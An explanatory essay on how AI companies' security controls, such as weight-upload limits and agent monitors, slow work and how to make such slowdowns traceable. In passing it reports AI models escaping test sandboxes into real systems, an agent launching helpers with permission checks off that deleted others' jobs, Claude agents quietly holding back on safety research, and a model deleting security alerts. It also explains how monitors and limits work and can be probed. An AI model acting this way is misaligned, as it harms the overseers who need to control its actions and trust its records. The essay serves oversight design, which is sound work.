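Different causes of worse answers tend to produce different patterns, although a drop in quality alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. A drop caused by a bug usually begins with a particular release. The effects of rationing should be worst at busy hours and ease when the company gets more capacity. A filter for dangerous requests should affect answers on some subjects but not equally difficult work on others.

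An outsider could look for these patterns by repeating a fixed set of tasks at different hours and on different versions of the product, including some pairs of tasks that differ only in subject. Running the same model through the API with the same effort setting would also help. In March 2026, a gap between Claude Code and the API would have suggested that the problem was in the product rather than the model. But one user with a few dozen tasks could not have detected a 3% drop, so a large customer or an independent tester would need to run these tests.

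Even a clear pattern can suggest the wrong cause. Anthropic's compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and servers often form larger batches when they are busy, so such a bug could look exactly like rationing. The Codex security measure depended on how a user's computer was set up, not on the subject of the request. The developer found it by comparing the settings in an ordinary terminal with those inside Codex.

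The lower reasoning effort is harder to classify, because the same change shortened waits for users and lowered costs for Anthropic. Testing the answers can't show which mattered more to the people who approved it. Documents written before the complaints began, like those the Italian competition authority found when it inspected Apple's offices, would be better evidence.

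## Upload limits and monitoring inside AI companies

Customers who thought Claude or Codex was getting worse could compare experiences in public. But when a control slows an AI company's own staff and systems, outsiders usually find out only if the company publishes an account. Two such controls are upload limits, which cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model, and monitors that check what AI agents do inside the company. In 2026 OpenAI described long delays from its new monitoring and security rules. No known public record shows that upload limits have slowed anyone.

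### How a low ceiling protects a large file

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. Many follow common practice, but one that Anthropic called more unusual and experimental limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights.

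The limit works because weights are large and ordinary output is small. In April 2026 Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", while a 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. Suppose, for illustration, a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the ceiling is 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take 100 days, but the same ceiling would allow about 1.7 million answers of that length a day. A popular AI service may send far more than that in total, so a company would have to set such low ceilings for separate parts of its systems.

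Upload limits slow the theft of model weights, which helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Anthropic's security systems can block suspicious traffic once they detect it. In 2025 the company called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it became very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. It described the limits as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it said it might eventually have to do.

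Suppose an engineer needs to send 50 gigabytes of test results to a partner. If the system queues the data, the transfer takes five days. The engineer sees only a very slow upload and may suspect the storage system, the network or the partner's server. A program that gives up after an hour will have sent about 0.4 gigabytes and will record a timeout. If the system instead refuses the transfer and gives the reason, the engineer can ask for an exception the same morning. Queuing makes sense for a transfer that is slightly over the limit and will finish within minutes, but refusing a large one causes the engineer less trouble.

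### Bursts and exceptions

A company can soften the limit with a burst allowance, like the one Linux offers for processor time. If the allowance holds at most *B*, the weights have size *W* and the daily ceiling is *r*, a thief who starts with a full allowance needs

(*W* − *B*) / *r* days.

An allowance of 50 gigabytes is worthwhile because it lets the engineer's transfer go out immediately after five quiet days, while reducing the time needed to copy the weights only from 100 days to 95. An allowance of 500 gigabytes would reduce it to 50 days.

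Exceptions are riskier. If a team moving to a new data centre gets permission to send 1 terabyte a day, a thief who can use the same route can steal that much in a day. If nobody closes the exception after the move, the company loses most of the protection, but the limit still appears on its list of controls. Anthropic's rule for access to the weights themselves guards against this by making permission expire automatically. An employee must also give a reason and get a second person's approval.

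Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and to better track how quickly it dealt with them. So exceptions existed, but the company didn't publish how many, or whether staff had requested any of them because of the upload limits.

### What is publicly known about the limits

There is likewise no known public record of anyone blaming Anthropic's upload limits for an unrelated fault. Anthropic said that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It said that its new rules for reviewing code did not significantly slow its engineers, but it did not say the same about the upload limits.

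This silence is weak evidence that the limits cause no trouble. An engineer who waits five days for a file complains to a colleague rather than on a public forum, and may not know a limit is responsible. The limits were still in place in August 2026, when Anthropic listed them among ten controls that protect its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the upload limits have known gaps. Redacting the caveats to keep such gaps from attackers is reasonable, but it also hides how much protection the limits provide.

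Anthropic has since added a stricter rule. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default among the results of a security effort that began in April. Under that rule, a transfer to an unapproved destination fails instead of slowing down. As with a firewall, an engineer can more easily see why if the cluster rejects the connection than if it silently drops it.

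### Checking before an action or afterwards

AI companies now use agents to write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs. A monitor can check an agent's action before it happens or review the record later.

Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that takes 200 actions waits almost seven minutes in total, and its user may think the model is slow. False alarms are more disruptive. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, every flag ends the task, and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 200-action tasks will end early. The cause is easy to trace, though, if the monitor reports what it stopped.

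A monitor that checks an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay the agent. The company can also use slower, more accurate models and save computing power by checking only a sample. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors checked a quarter of the exchanges in which the company's most common coding agents took actions. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

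A company can't simply use a monitor designed for later review to block actions. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. If it flagged 1% of actions at random and each flag ended the task, about 87% of 200-action tasks would not finish. Real flags probably cluster in a few sessions, which would lower that share, but staff would still find such a monitor hard to work with.

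Checking later is a problem when an action can't be undone. A company may be able to restore a deleted file, but it can't take back data that has reached a stranger. Anthropic itself called later review unsuitable for irreversible actions. It makes sense to check those actions before they happen and the rest afterward, which also keeps most of the delay away from ordinary work.

Events in the summer of 2026 pushed Anthropic towards checking first. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left the outside tester's environment connected to the internet. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cited the 141,006 test runs that the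 company reviewed in its search for further incidents, and asked whether it could now confirm that there were no other cases.

Anthropic then built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic briefly paused its own security tests while it made these changes, and paused the riskier parts of its training on unreleased models for several weeks.

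### What monitoring cost OpenAI

In a similar incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment during a safety test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

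Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the incident cost between $4 million and $15 million.

In the new monitoring, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false positive. The monitoring still mostly checks activity after it happens, but with a short delay. Because three teams would know about a pause, staff are also unlikely to mistake it for a network fault.

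OpenAI confirms the widely reported overhead of about 20%. The figure is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors, and it varies between jobs. For every 100 units of computing power those models use, the monitors use about 20 more. This does not mean that all of OpenAI's work became 20% slower. If OpenAI could not add any computing power, it would have to cut the monitored work by about 17% to make room for the monitors.

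The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its computing power the monitors cover. If monitored work accounted for 30% of the company's computing use, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share. A spokesperson said customers would not pay the cost.

### Where the computing power went

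OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) shows how the company's restrictions affected research. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran programs during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

The second restriction, which is more informative, came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities and required staff to run it only in more secure environments. In the training OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% over the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

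These figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of the processors before the restriction and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who looked only at the total could have concluded that the new rule had almost no effect, though researchers working on Astra would have disagreed. A team that suddenly has fewer processors for Astra might also wrongly suspect a hardware shortage if nobody has told it about the rule.

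OpenAI could trace the change because it knew when each restriction began and which models it covered. But the figures measure computing power and don't show how much progress researchers made. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went into testing the new safety and security measures. Researchers who moved to other models may have done useful work there or may just have been filling time. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers substituting other models and matches what staff have described.

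The restrictions held up safety research too. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which kept that delay shorter.

### Missing and unread records

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed that classifiers that should have screened contractors' conversations with Claude for biological misuse were off from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. During that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models.

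When this control failed, it let requests through. Logging was also off, so an absence of flags looked the same as an absence of dangerous requests. Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the saved conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

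In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is points out that the problem was discovered through the deletion rather than through monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

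A record is also of little use if nobody reads it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looks harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, although it recognised it as legitimate safety research. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine the existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

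The automatic scores continued to look normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. This was like other silent slowdowns, except that Anthropic had not added a control to make the agents hold back. The cause was unusually easy to find because the agents had written down their reason. If they hadn't, the researchers might have concluded that the problem was simply hard.

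### Evidence of pressure on safety measures

The clearest sign that pressure can weaken a control comes from Anthropic's account of its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Automated monitors flag environments where a model can earn rewards by cheating, and a human decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training for longer.

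Anthropic documents both the backlog and the dismissals. It is plausible to infer that the backlog caused the dismissals, and research on workarounds in other workplaces is consistent with this. The reviewers had blamed the monitor for a fault in the environment. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the monitors more precise.

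Anthropic also accepted a considerable slowdown to resolve the problem. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after its teams had fixed them. In the security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

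A change to Anthropic's security standard is harder to interpret. The ASL-3 standard was supposed to protect model weights against theft by employees, among others. In May 2025, days before the standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed this requirement to cover only employees who had no access to systems that process the weights and could not request temporary access. This excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, though they still needed a second person's approval to access the weights.

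Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections further as it prepared for higher security levels, and when it announced ASL-3, it named defenses against sophisticated insiders as an area for improvement. In an online discussion of the standard, an Anthropic employee said their personal impression was that the company broadly met it in letter and spirit. The employee added that excluding an attacker from the standard did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by that person.

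The timing suggests that Anthropic narrowed the requirement because it could not yet meet the broader one. Its April 2026 risk update supports this reading, stating that defending against such insiders would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." But no known public document shows that staff had complained about being slowed down, or that such complaints influenced the change.

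Outside reviewers can test a company's account of its own controls, but their access depends on the company. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

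Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed only minor wording and details, not their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress the criticism. The veto could still have made the reviewers more cautious, but nothing in the review shows that it did. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and expect different terms for future reviews.

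In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside evaluators were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection with a capped number of requests and reached the cap before finishing large tests, so the throttling slowed the safety work itself. A short report from such an evaluator may mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator ran out of requests, so it should state how much testing the cap prevented.

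Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. That explanation is plausible, but competition to release models and the rising cost of large tests would also leave testers with too little time and access. The testers' accounts show that some of them had less time, but they don't show that any company shortened a test to avoid a bad result.

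By November, some of the pressure was in the opposite direction. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Because the employees' views come from a news report, it is hard to judge how widely their colleagues share them. The companies' replies are on the record, so customers have at least been told in advance that a safety measure may be the reason a model is late.

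## Making a slowdown traceable and keeping the control in place

Staff can rarely remove a control that slows them down, but they can put up with it, complain, or work around it. Workarounds are the worst of these for safety, because the control officially remains in place but protects less than its owners think. Most research on workarounds comes from offices and hospitals, but AI companies face similar pressures.

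### Why people work around controls

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort against the benefits to themselves and the company. The paper likens their willingness to comply to a budget. People comply up to a certain point, and less after that.

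Suppose an employee will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day, and passwords and approvals already take 12. A new five-minute check would exceed that limit, and the employee may respond by skipping an older, more important check. The study's 17 interviews are too few to show where the limit lies or whether it works like a fixed total. If it does, silent slowdowns are a particular problem, because an employee who blames security for an ordinary network delay may have less patience left for real controls.

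*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews from one multinational company. All the participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. But 47 described security rules that slowed their work, and 53 described a security measure that blocked it.

Thirteen participants mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts because new access took so long to arrange. One new team member waited about four months and got access shortly before leaving. Another 12 participants kept working files on their laptops because of trouble with the VPN, the encrypted connection to the company's network. One of them complained about a slow network and didn't mention security. A slow connection can therefore lead staff to keep sensitive files outside a protected system, whether or not a control made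 it slow.

Clear refusals led to workarounds too. When security blocked their work, 43 participants turned to unofficial methods, such as asking a sender to change a file's extension so it would pass the filter. An error message doesn't help much if people have no approved way to finish the job. Eight participants felt the company ignored their reported concerns. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints doesn't prove security is working.

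The participants were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, so the counts don't show how common these habits were among other staff. The study also didn't measure whether any workaround led to a security breach. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also identifies the conflict between security and productive work as a reason employees break the rules.

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on each medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns them if the two don't match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006 using observation, interviews, staff meetings, an analysis of possible failures, and system logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes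 to doorjambs, carts or their belt rings so that they could scan them away from the bedside.

In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. These figures don't show how common workarounds were, because some overrides had good reasons, such as a torn barcode, and some workarounds, such as scanning a copied barcode on a doorjamb, would look normal in the logs. The study didn't measure how many patients the workarounds harmed. It did find evidence that the check was useful, since 23,828 mismatch warnings over a later year apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient.

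Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a later study of 44 nurses giving 884 medications at a Norwegian hospital. The nurses departed from the barcode policy in more than half of the observations. Some workarounds also recur across studies. Koppel and colleagues saw computer carts left in hallways because they were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged in. *I know I shouldn't but …* describes nurses leaving the workstation in the corridor and memorising which medicines to give.

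In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains how an organisation can drift towards an accident without anybody deciding to take a large risk. People constantly make small changes to how they work. Managers favour cheaper methods and staff favour easier ones, so work moves towards the limit of what is safe. If there are several layers of protection, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so nobody has a reason to move back.

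Rasmussen's examples include the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, where people made separate decisions about equipment, cargo, passengers, docking and schedules without being able to see how these combined to make the ship unsafe. He recommends making the limits of safe operation visible and giving people a chance to learn to work near them. He is less optimistic about safety campaigns, which help only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

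This is a conceptual model and doesn't predict how quickly a control will weaken. It also draws on accident investigations, which leave out organisations that noticed the drift and corrected it. But it explains why pressure on a useful control tends to weaken it, since staff feel the delay every day but may never notice the accidents the control prevents.

### GitHub's leftover emergency rules

A control can also last too long. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes rules that engineers at the software-hosting company added during past attacks and never removed. Users complained on social media that they got "too many requests" errors after following a link or opening a few pages.

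The rules matched requests that had both a technical fingerprint once strongly associated with abuse and patterns specific to GitHub. Some legitimate requests from logged-out users also matched. Only about 0.5 to 0.9% of requests with a suspicious fingerprint also had the GitHub-specific patterns, but GitHub blocked every request that matched both.

In the hour before the cleanup, GitHub wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests. That is too few to notice on a chart of total traffic, but over 100 million requests it means 3,000 to 4,000 wrongful blocks. The same people were probably blocked repeatedly, because a request that matched the rule never got through.

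The error was immediate and gave a reason, but the reason was misleading. These users had not made too many requests, and waiting would not have helped if their next request matched the same rule. They could easily have blamed their browser or someone else on their network.

GitHub's engineers worked backwards from the complaints, which gave them times and a rough description of what users had been doing. Logs from the outermost layer of GitHub's systems showed that the requests had arrived, and logs from the application layer showed that the users had received error code 429. The engineers then compared the requests with the protection rules to find which rules had matched. Tracing the requests took work because several layers could block them, and each layer's logs used a different format.

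GitHub compared what each rule was now blocking with what it was meant to block. It deleted the outdated rules and kept those that still protected against current threats. It also decided to treat emergency rules as temporary by default, require a documented decision to make one permanent, and improve its ability to trace a block to its source. It reports no results for these changes.

### Reason codes

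GitHub's error, 429, is a standard web status code meaning "Too Many Requests". A server can add a Retry-After field, so a program that receives a value of 120 can wait two minutes instead of reporting a network fault or retrying immediately. But the code doesn't identify the rule that blocked the request.

More specific codes exist for DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. DNS servers long used a single "server failure" code for many different faults, including cases where a security check found that an address might be false. Without a reason for the failure, a program may ask another server, which may skip the check and return the false address, defeating the control. The internet standard *Extended DNS Errors* (Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, RFC 8914) cites an estimate that about 11% of clients ask another server in this way.

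The standard adds numbered codes for particular causes, and several of them identify who made the decision.

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Forged Answer | The server substituted another answer for policy reasons |
| 15 | Blocked | The server's operator chose to block the name |
| 16 | Censored | An outside body required the block |
| 17 | Filtered | The client asked for this kind of filtering |
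| 18 | Prohibited | The server does not accept requests from this client |

A user who gets code 17 can change their own filter settings, while a user who gets code 16 would have to raise the issue with someone other than the server's operator. The codes can also accompany an apparently successful response, so "Forged Answer" is a useful model for AI services. A service that reroutes a request could attach a similar code to the fallback model's answer, letting a program use the answer and still record the substitution.

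In *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS*, Wing, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose that the response to a filtered request include a contact address, an explanation, a more detailed error code and the name of the organisation that filtered it. They warn that users who don't know why a site is blocked may switch to an unfiltered service and lose the filter's protection against malicious sites. Under their proposal, a program must ignore the contact address unless it has verified the server's identity, because an attacker could otherwise direct users to a fake help desk. In August 2026, the proposal was with the editors who prepare internet standards for publication.

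### Counters, owners and expiry dates

Each control needs its own counter. Suppose three monitors together hold 120 of an AI agent's actions on Monday and 600 on Tuesday. The total shows that something has changed, but not which monitor to investigate. If separate counters show that the network monitor's holds rose from 40 to 520 after an update, engineers know to start there.

A counter should also record how many actions the control checked. Anthropic could have discovered much sooner that filters were missing from contractors' conversations by comparing the number of messages the service handled with the number the filter checked. The message count has to come from outside the filter, because whatever turns off the filter may turn off its log too.

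For each control, the company should name someone responsible for acting on these figures. For example, suppose an engineer adds an emergency rule on 3 March to block uploads to a file-sharing site, names the head of network security as its owner and sets it to expire on 31 March. A week before it expires, the owner receives the rule's counts and a sample of 100 blocked uploads. If 90 are legitimate, the owner can narrow the rule or let it expire. Keeping it requires a written reason and a new expiry date.

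An emergency block can expire automatically if the abuse would visibly return without it. Automatic expiry is dangerous for a control against a rare catastrophe, such as the theft of a model's weights, because nobody may notice that the protection has gone. If the owner of such a control misses its review date, the control should stay on and the owner's manager should get an alert.

### A limit on delay

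Operators can state in advance how much delay is acceptable. A company might promise that its monitor will decide on 99% of actions within two seconds, and that staff will decide on the rest within 30 minutes.

Even with a promise like this, users can have slow tasks, because an agent that takes hundreds of actions will probably run into at least one slow check. The company should also limit the total delay per task, perhaps to five minutes for 95% of tasks. If the monitor records its delays, a user can tell whether a particular task exceeded the limit.

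The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor runs out of time to review an action. An action that can't be undone should fail with an explanation. A reversible one could go ahead and be reviewed later, unless it is risky enough that an attacker could overload the monitor to get it through before review.

Limits are useful for human approvals too. If the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied had promised to arrange access within ten working days, the new employee's manager could have treated the four-month wait as a breach. The team would have had less reason to share accounts.

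### Measuring the cost

Comparing speeds before and after a company introduces a control can be misleading, because a new model or a busier network may also affect speed. A better method is to divide similar low-risk tasks at random into two groups, and have the monitor check each action before it happens in one group and afterwards in the other.

Suppose 5,000 tasks in each group take an average of 31.2 minutes with advance checks and 30 minutes without them, and individual times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The difference is 1.2 minutes, or 4%. Its standard error is

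15 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.3 minutes.

The difference is four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 tasks in each group, the standard error would be about 2.1 minutes and the test would probably miss the same slowdown.

A company can't safely remove advance checks from dangerous actions to measure how much delay they add. The result therefore applies only to tasks where checking afterward is acceptable, and advance checks may take longer on other tasks.

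Whether a control seems slow also depends on what it is compared with. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of hospital studies, reports that the extra steps slowed staff down, but also that barcode systems saved time compared with paper. Staff who remember the paper system and staff who imagine having no check at all may reasonably disagree about how much barcodes slow them down.

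### An off switch that leaves a record

The hospital barcode systems let nurses override a warning but required them to give a reason. In the month of logs that Koppel and colleagues analysed, 3,631 patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and 1,334 involved flat batteries or other equipment failures. Managers can fix such problems without weakening the check. In one hospital system, nurses distrusted the batteries and kept them constantly on charge, which wore them out faster, so the hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines.

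In 24,620 medication overrides, staff reported only that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. When one reason accounts for so many overrides, the operator should split it into more specific reasons.

At an AI company, an engineer could release a blocked transfer after choosing a reason and getting a second person's approval. The system would record both names, the time and the exact transfer, and the permission would end when the transfer finished. If staff override the monitor 200 times in a month to send files to the same approved partner, the monitor's owner can add that partner to the list of permitted destinations. If they override one action in ten, the monitor probably needs repair.

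An off switch can make it too easy to avoid a useful check. But the office workers who borrowed colleagues' accounts got around the control without one, and the logs then named the wrong person.

### A record for a held action

Suppose an AI agent working for a researcher tries to send 50 gigabytes of test results to a partner company, and a monitor holds the transfer for review. The record of the hold might look like this, with invented values.

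| Field | Value | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | H-20418 | Agent, researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Decision | Held before sending; no data has left the network | Agent, researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Reason code | OUTBOUND_REVIEW | Agent, researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Instruction | Do not retry; continue with other work | Agent, researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
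| Explanation | The destination is not on the approved list | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Start and deadline | 14:02; refuse at 14:32 if nobody has approved it | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| How to appeal | Contact the data security desk and quote H-20418 | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Control, owner and review date | Outbound monitor 3.4; head of network security; 1 March 2027 | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
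| Rule and risk score | Rule 17; score 0.83, threshold 0.80 | Monitoring staff, auditor |
| Reviewer | Name of the employee who decided | Monitoring staff, auditor |
| Outcome | False positive; released at 14:19 | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |
| Delay added | 17 minutes | Researcher, monitoring staff, auditor |

If the researcher's task finishes two hours late, this record explains 17 minutes of the delay. To rule out the monitor as the cause of the rest, the researcher also needs short entries for the actions the monitor allowed, such as "checked in 0.4 seconds, allowed".

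The agent gets just enough information to stop retrying and continue with other work. More detail might help it find a way around the monitor. The company should also store the record where the agent can't change it, since GPT-5.3-Codex deleted security alerts in one of OpenAI's tests.

Under the DNS proposal, a server that doesn't have room for every field drops the written explanation and the organisation's name first, and keeps the code and contact address for as long as possible. If several causes apply, the code gives the main one and the explanation lists them all. An AI monitor could do the same, so that even its shortest message would let the researcher ask for a review.

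### Deciding what to hide

Even a brief code can reveal something useful to an attacker. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that their "Prohibited" code may disclose that a name is on a blocklist. An operator deciding what to withhold should ask what an attacker could observe without the message.

Hiding the notice that a transfer was blocked conceals very little from a thief whose stolen file doesn't arrive. A secret size limit may also be easy to find. If the limit is between 1 and 1,024 gigabytes, a thief can locate it to within about a gigabyte in ten attempts by repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. Keeping the limit secret helps only if the company notices the attempts and stops them.

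Not telling users about a control hides more from them when the service returns a weaker answer under the same model's name, as with Anthropic's original limits on AI development requests. The operator could compromise by notifying the user a day later unless staff find evidence of abuse. The delay slows down an attacker testing the control, but an honest user may waste a day on a bad answer. The operator should have to justify that risk to an auditor for each control that delays notice.

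The public can learn a lot without seeing the exact rules. GitHub published its false-positive rate and explained how it traced the blocks, but simplified its diagram to avoid revealing specific defences. An AI company could publish how many actions each monitor checks and holds, the typical delay, and the share of reviewed flags that prove false.

Auditors need the details that the public can't see, including thresholds, overrides and a random sample of the actions that the control allowed. They should also test whether the records are complete. If an auditor runs 100 test actions at random times and all of them leave correct records, the rate of missing or incorrect records for such actions is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. The test is less convincing if the company can recognise the auditor's actions and treat them differently.

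### Objections to making controls visible

People stop paying attention to warnings that appear too often. Koppel and colleagues found that scanners beeped for most functions, so nurses could confuse a warning with a confirmation or ignore both. Some staff muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. Wing and colleagues raise a similar concern that when blocked websites produce security-certificate errors, people learn to click through them.

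This is a good reason to interrupt people rarely, but a much weaker reason not to keep records, because people can ignore a record until they need to explain a delay. An operator could log every check but notify users only when a control changes an answer, stops an action or exceeds its delay limit.

Publishing how much a control slows a system also helps people who want to remove the control. In the example above, opponents could cite a 4% slowdown, while supporters might be unable to cite a disaster that the control prevented. Hospitals can count the mismatches that barcode checks catch, but a monitor designed to stop the theft of a model might run for years without detecting a real attempt.

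Tests can provide some evidence of the benefit. The company could report that the monitor slowed tasks by 4% and stopped 96 of 100 simulated thefts. These figures don't show how likely a real theft is, so they aren't enough to decide whether the monitor is worth keeping. But if the company withheld the slowdown figure, people could still make their own estimates. Staff who know only that their work is slow may blame the monitor for far more than a 4% slowdown, particularly if the network is also unreliable.

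It may also be easier to remove a control that people understand. That helps when the control does little good, as with GitHub's outdated rules, but a company may also remove a useful control because its drawbacks are easy to see. Hiding a control is poor protection against losing it when staff can work around it, since they may stop following the rule while it officially remains in place. Customers often can't work around a control, so one hidden from them may well last longer. The better argument for openness with customers is that they can report mistakes and decide whether to rely on the service.

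Companies can guard against hasty removal by requiring as much documentation to remove a control as to keep it. The person proposing the removal should have to name the harm the control prevents, identify what else would prevent it, and show that somebody has recently tested that alternative. This addresses the problem Rasmussen saw at Zeebrugge, where people made separate decisions without knowing the state of the other protections. The team the control slows down should take part in the decision but not make it alone. If the control is causing an emergency, its owner could still suspend it for a few hours, provided the owner records the reason and the control restarts automatically.
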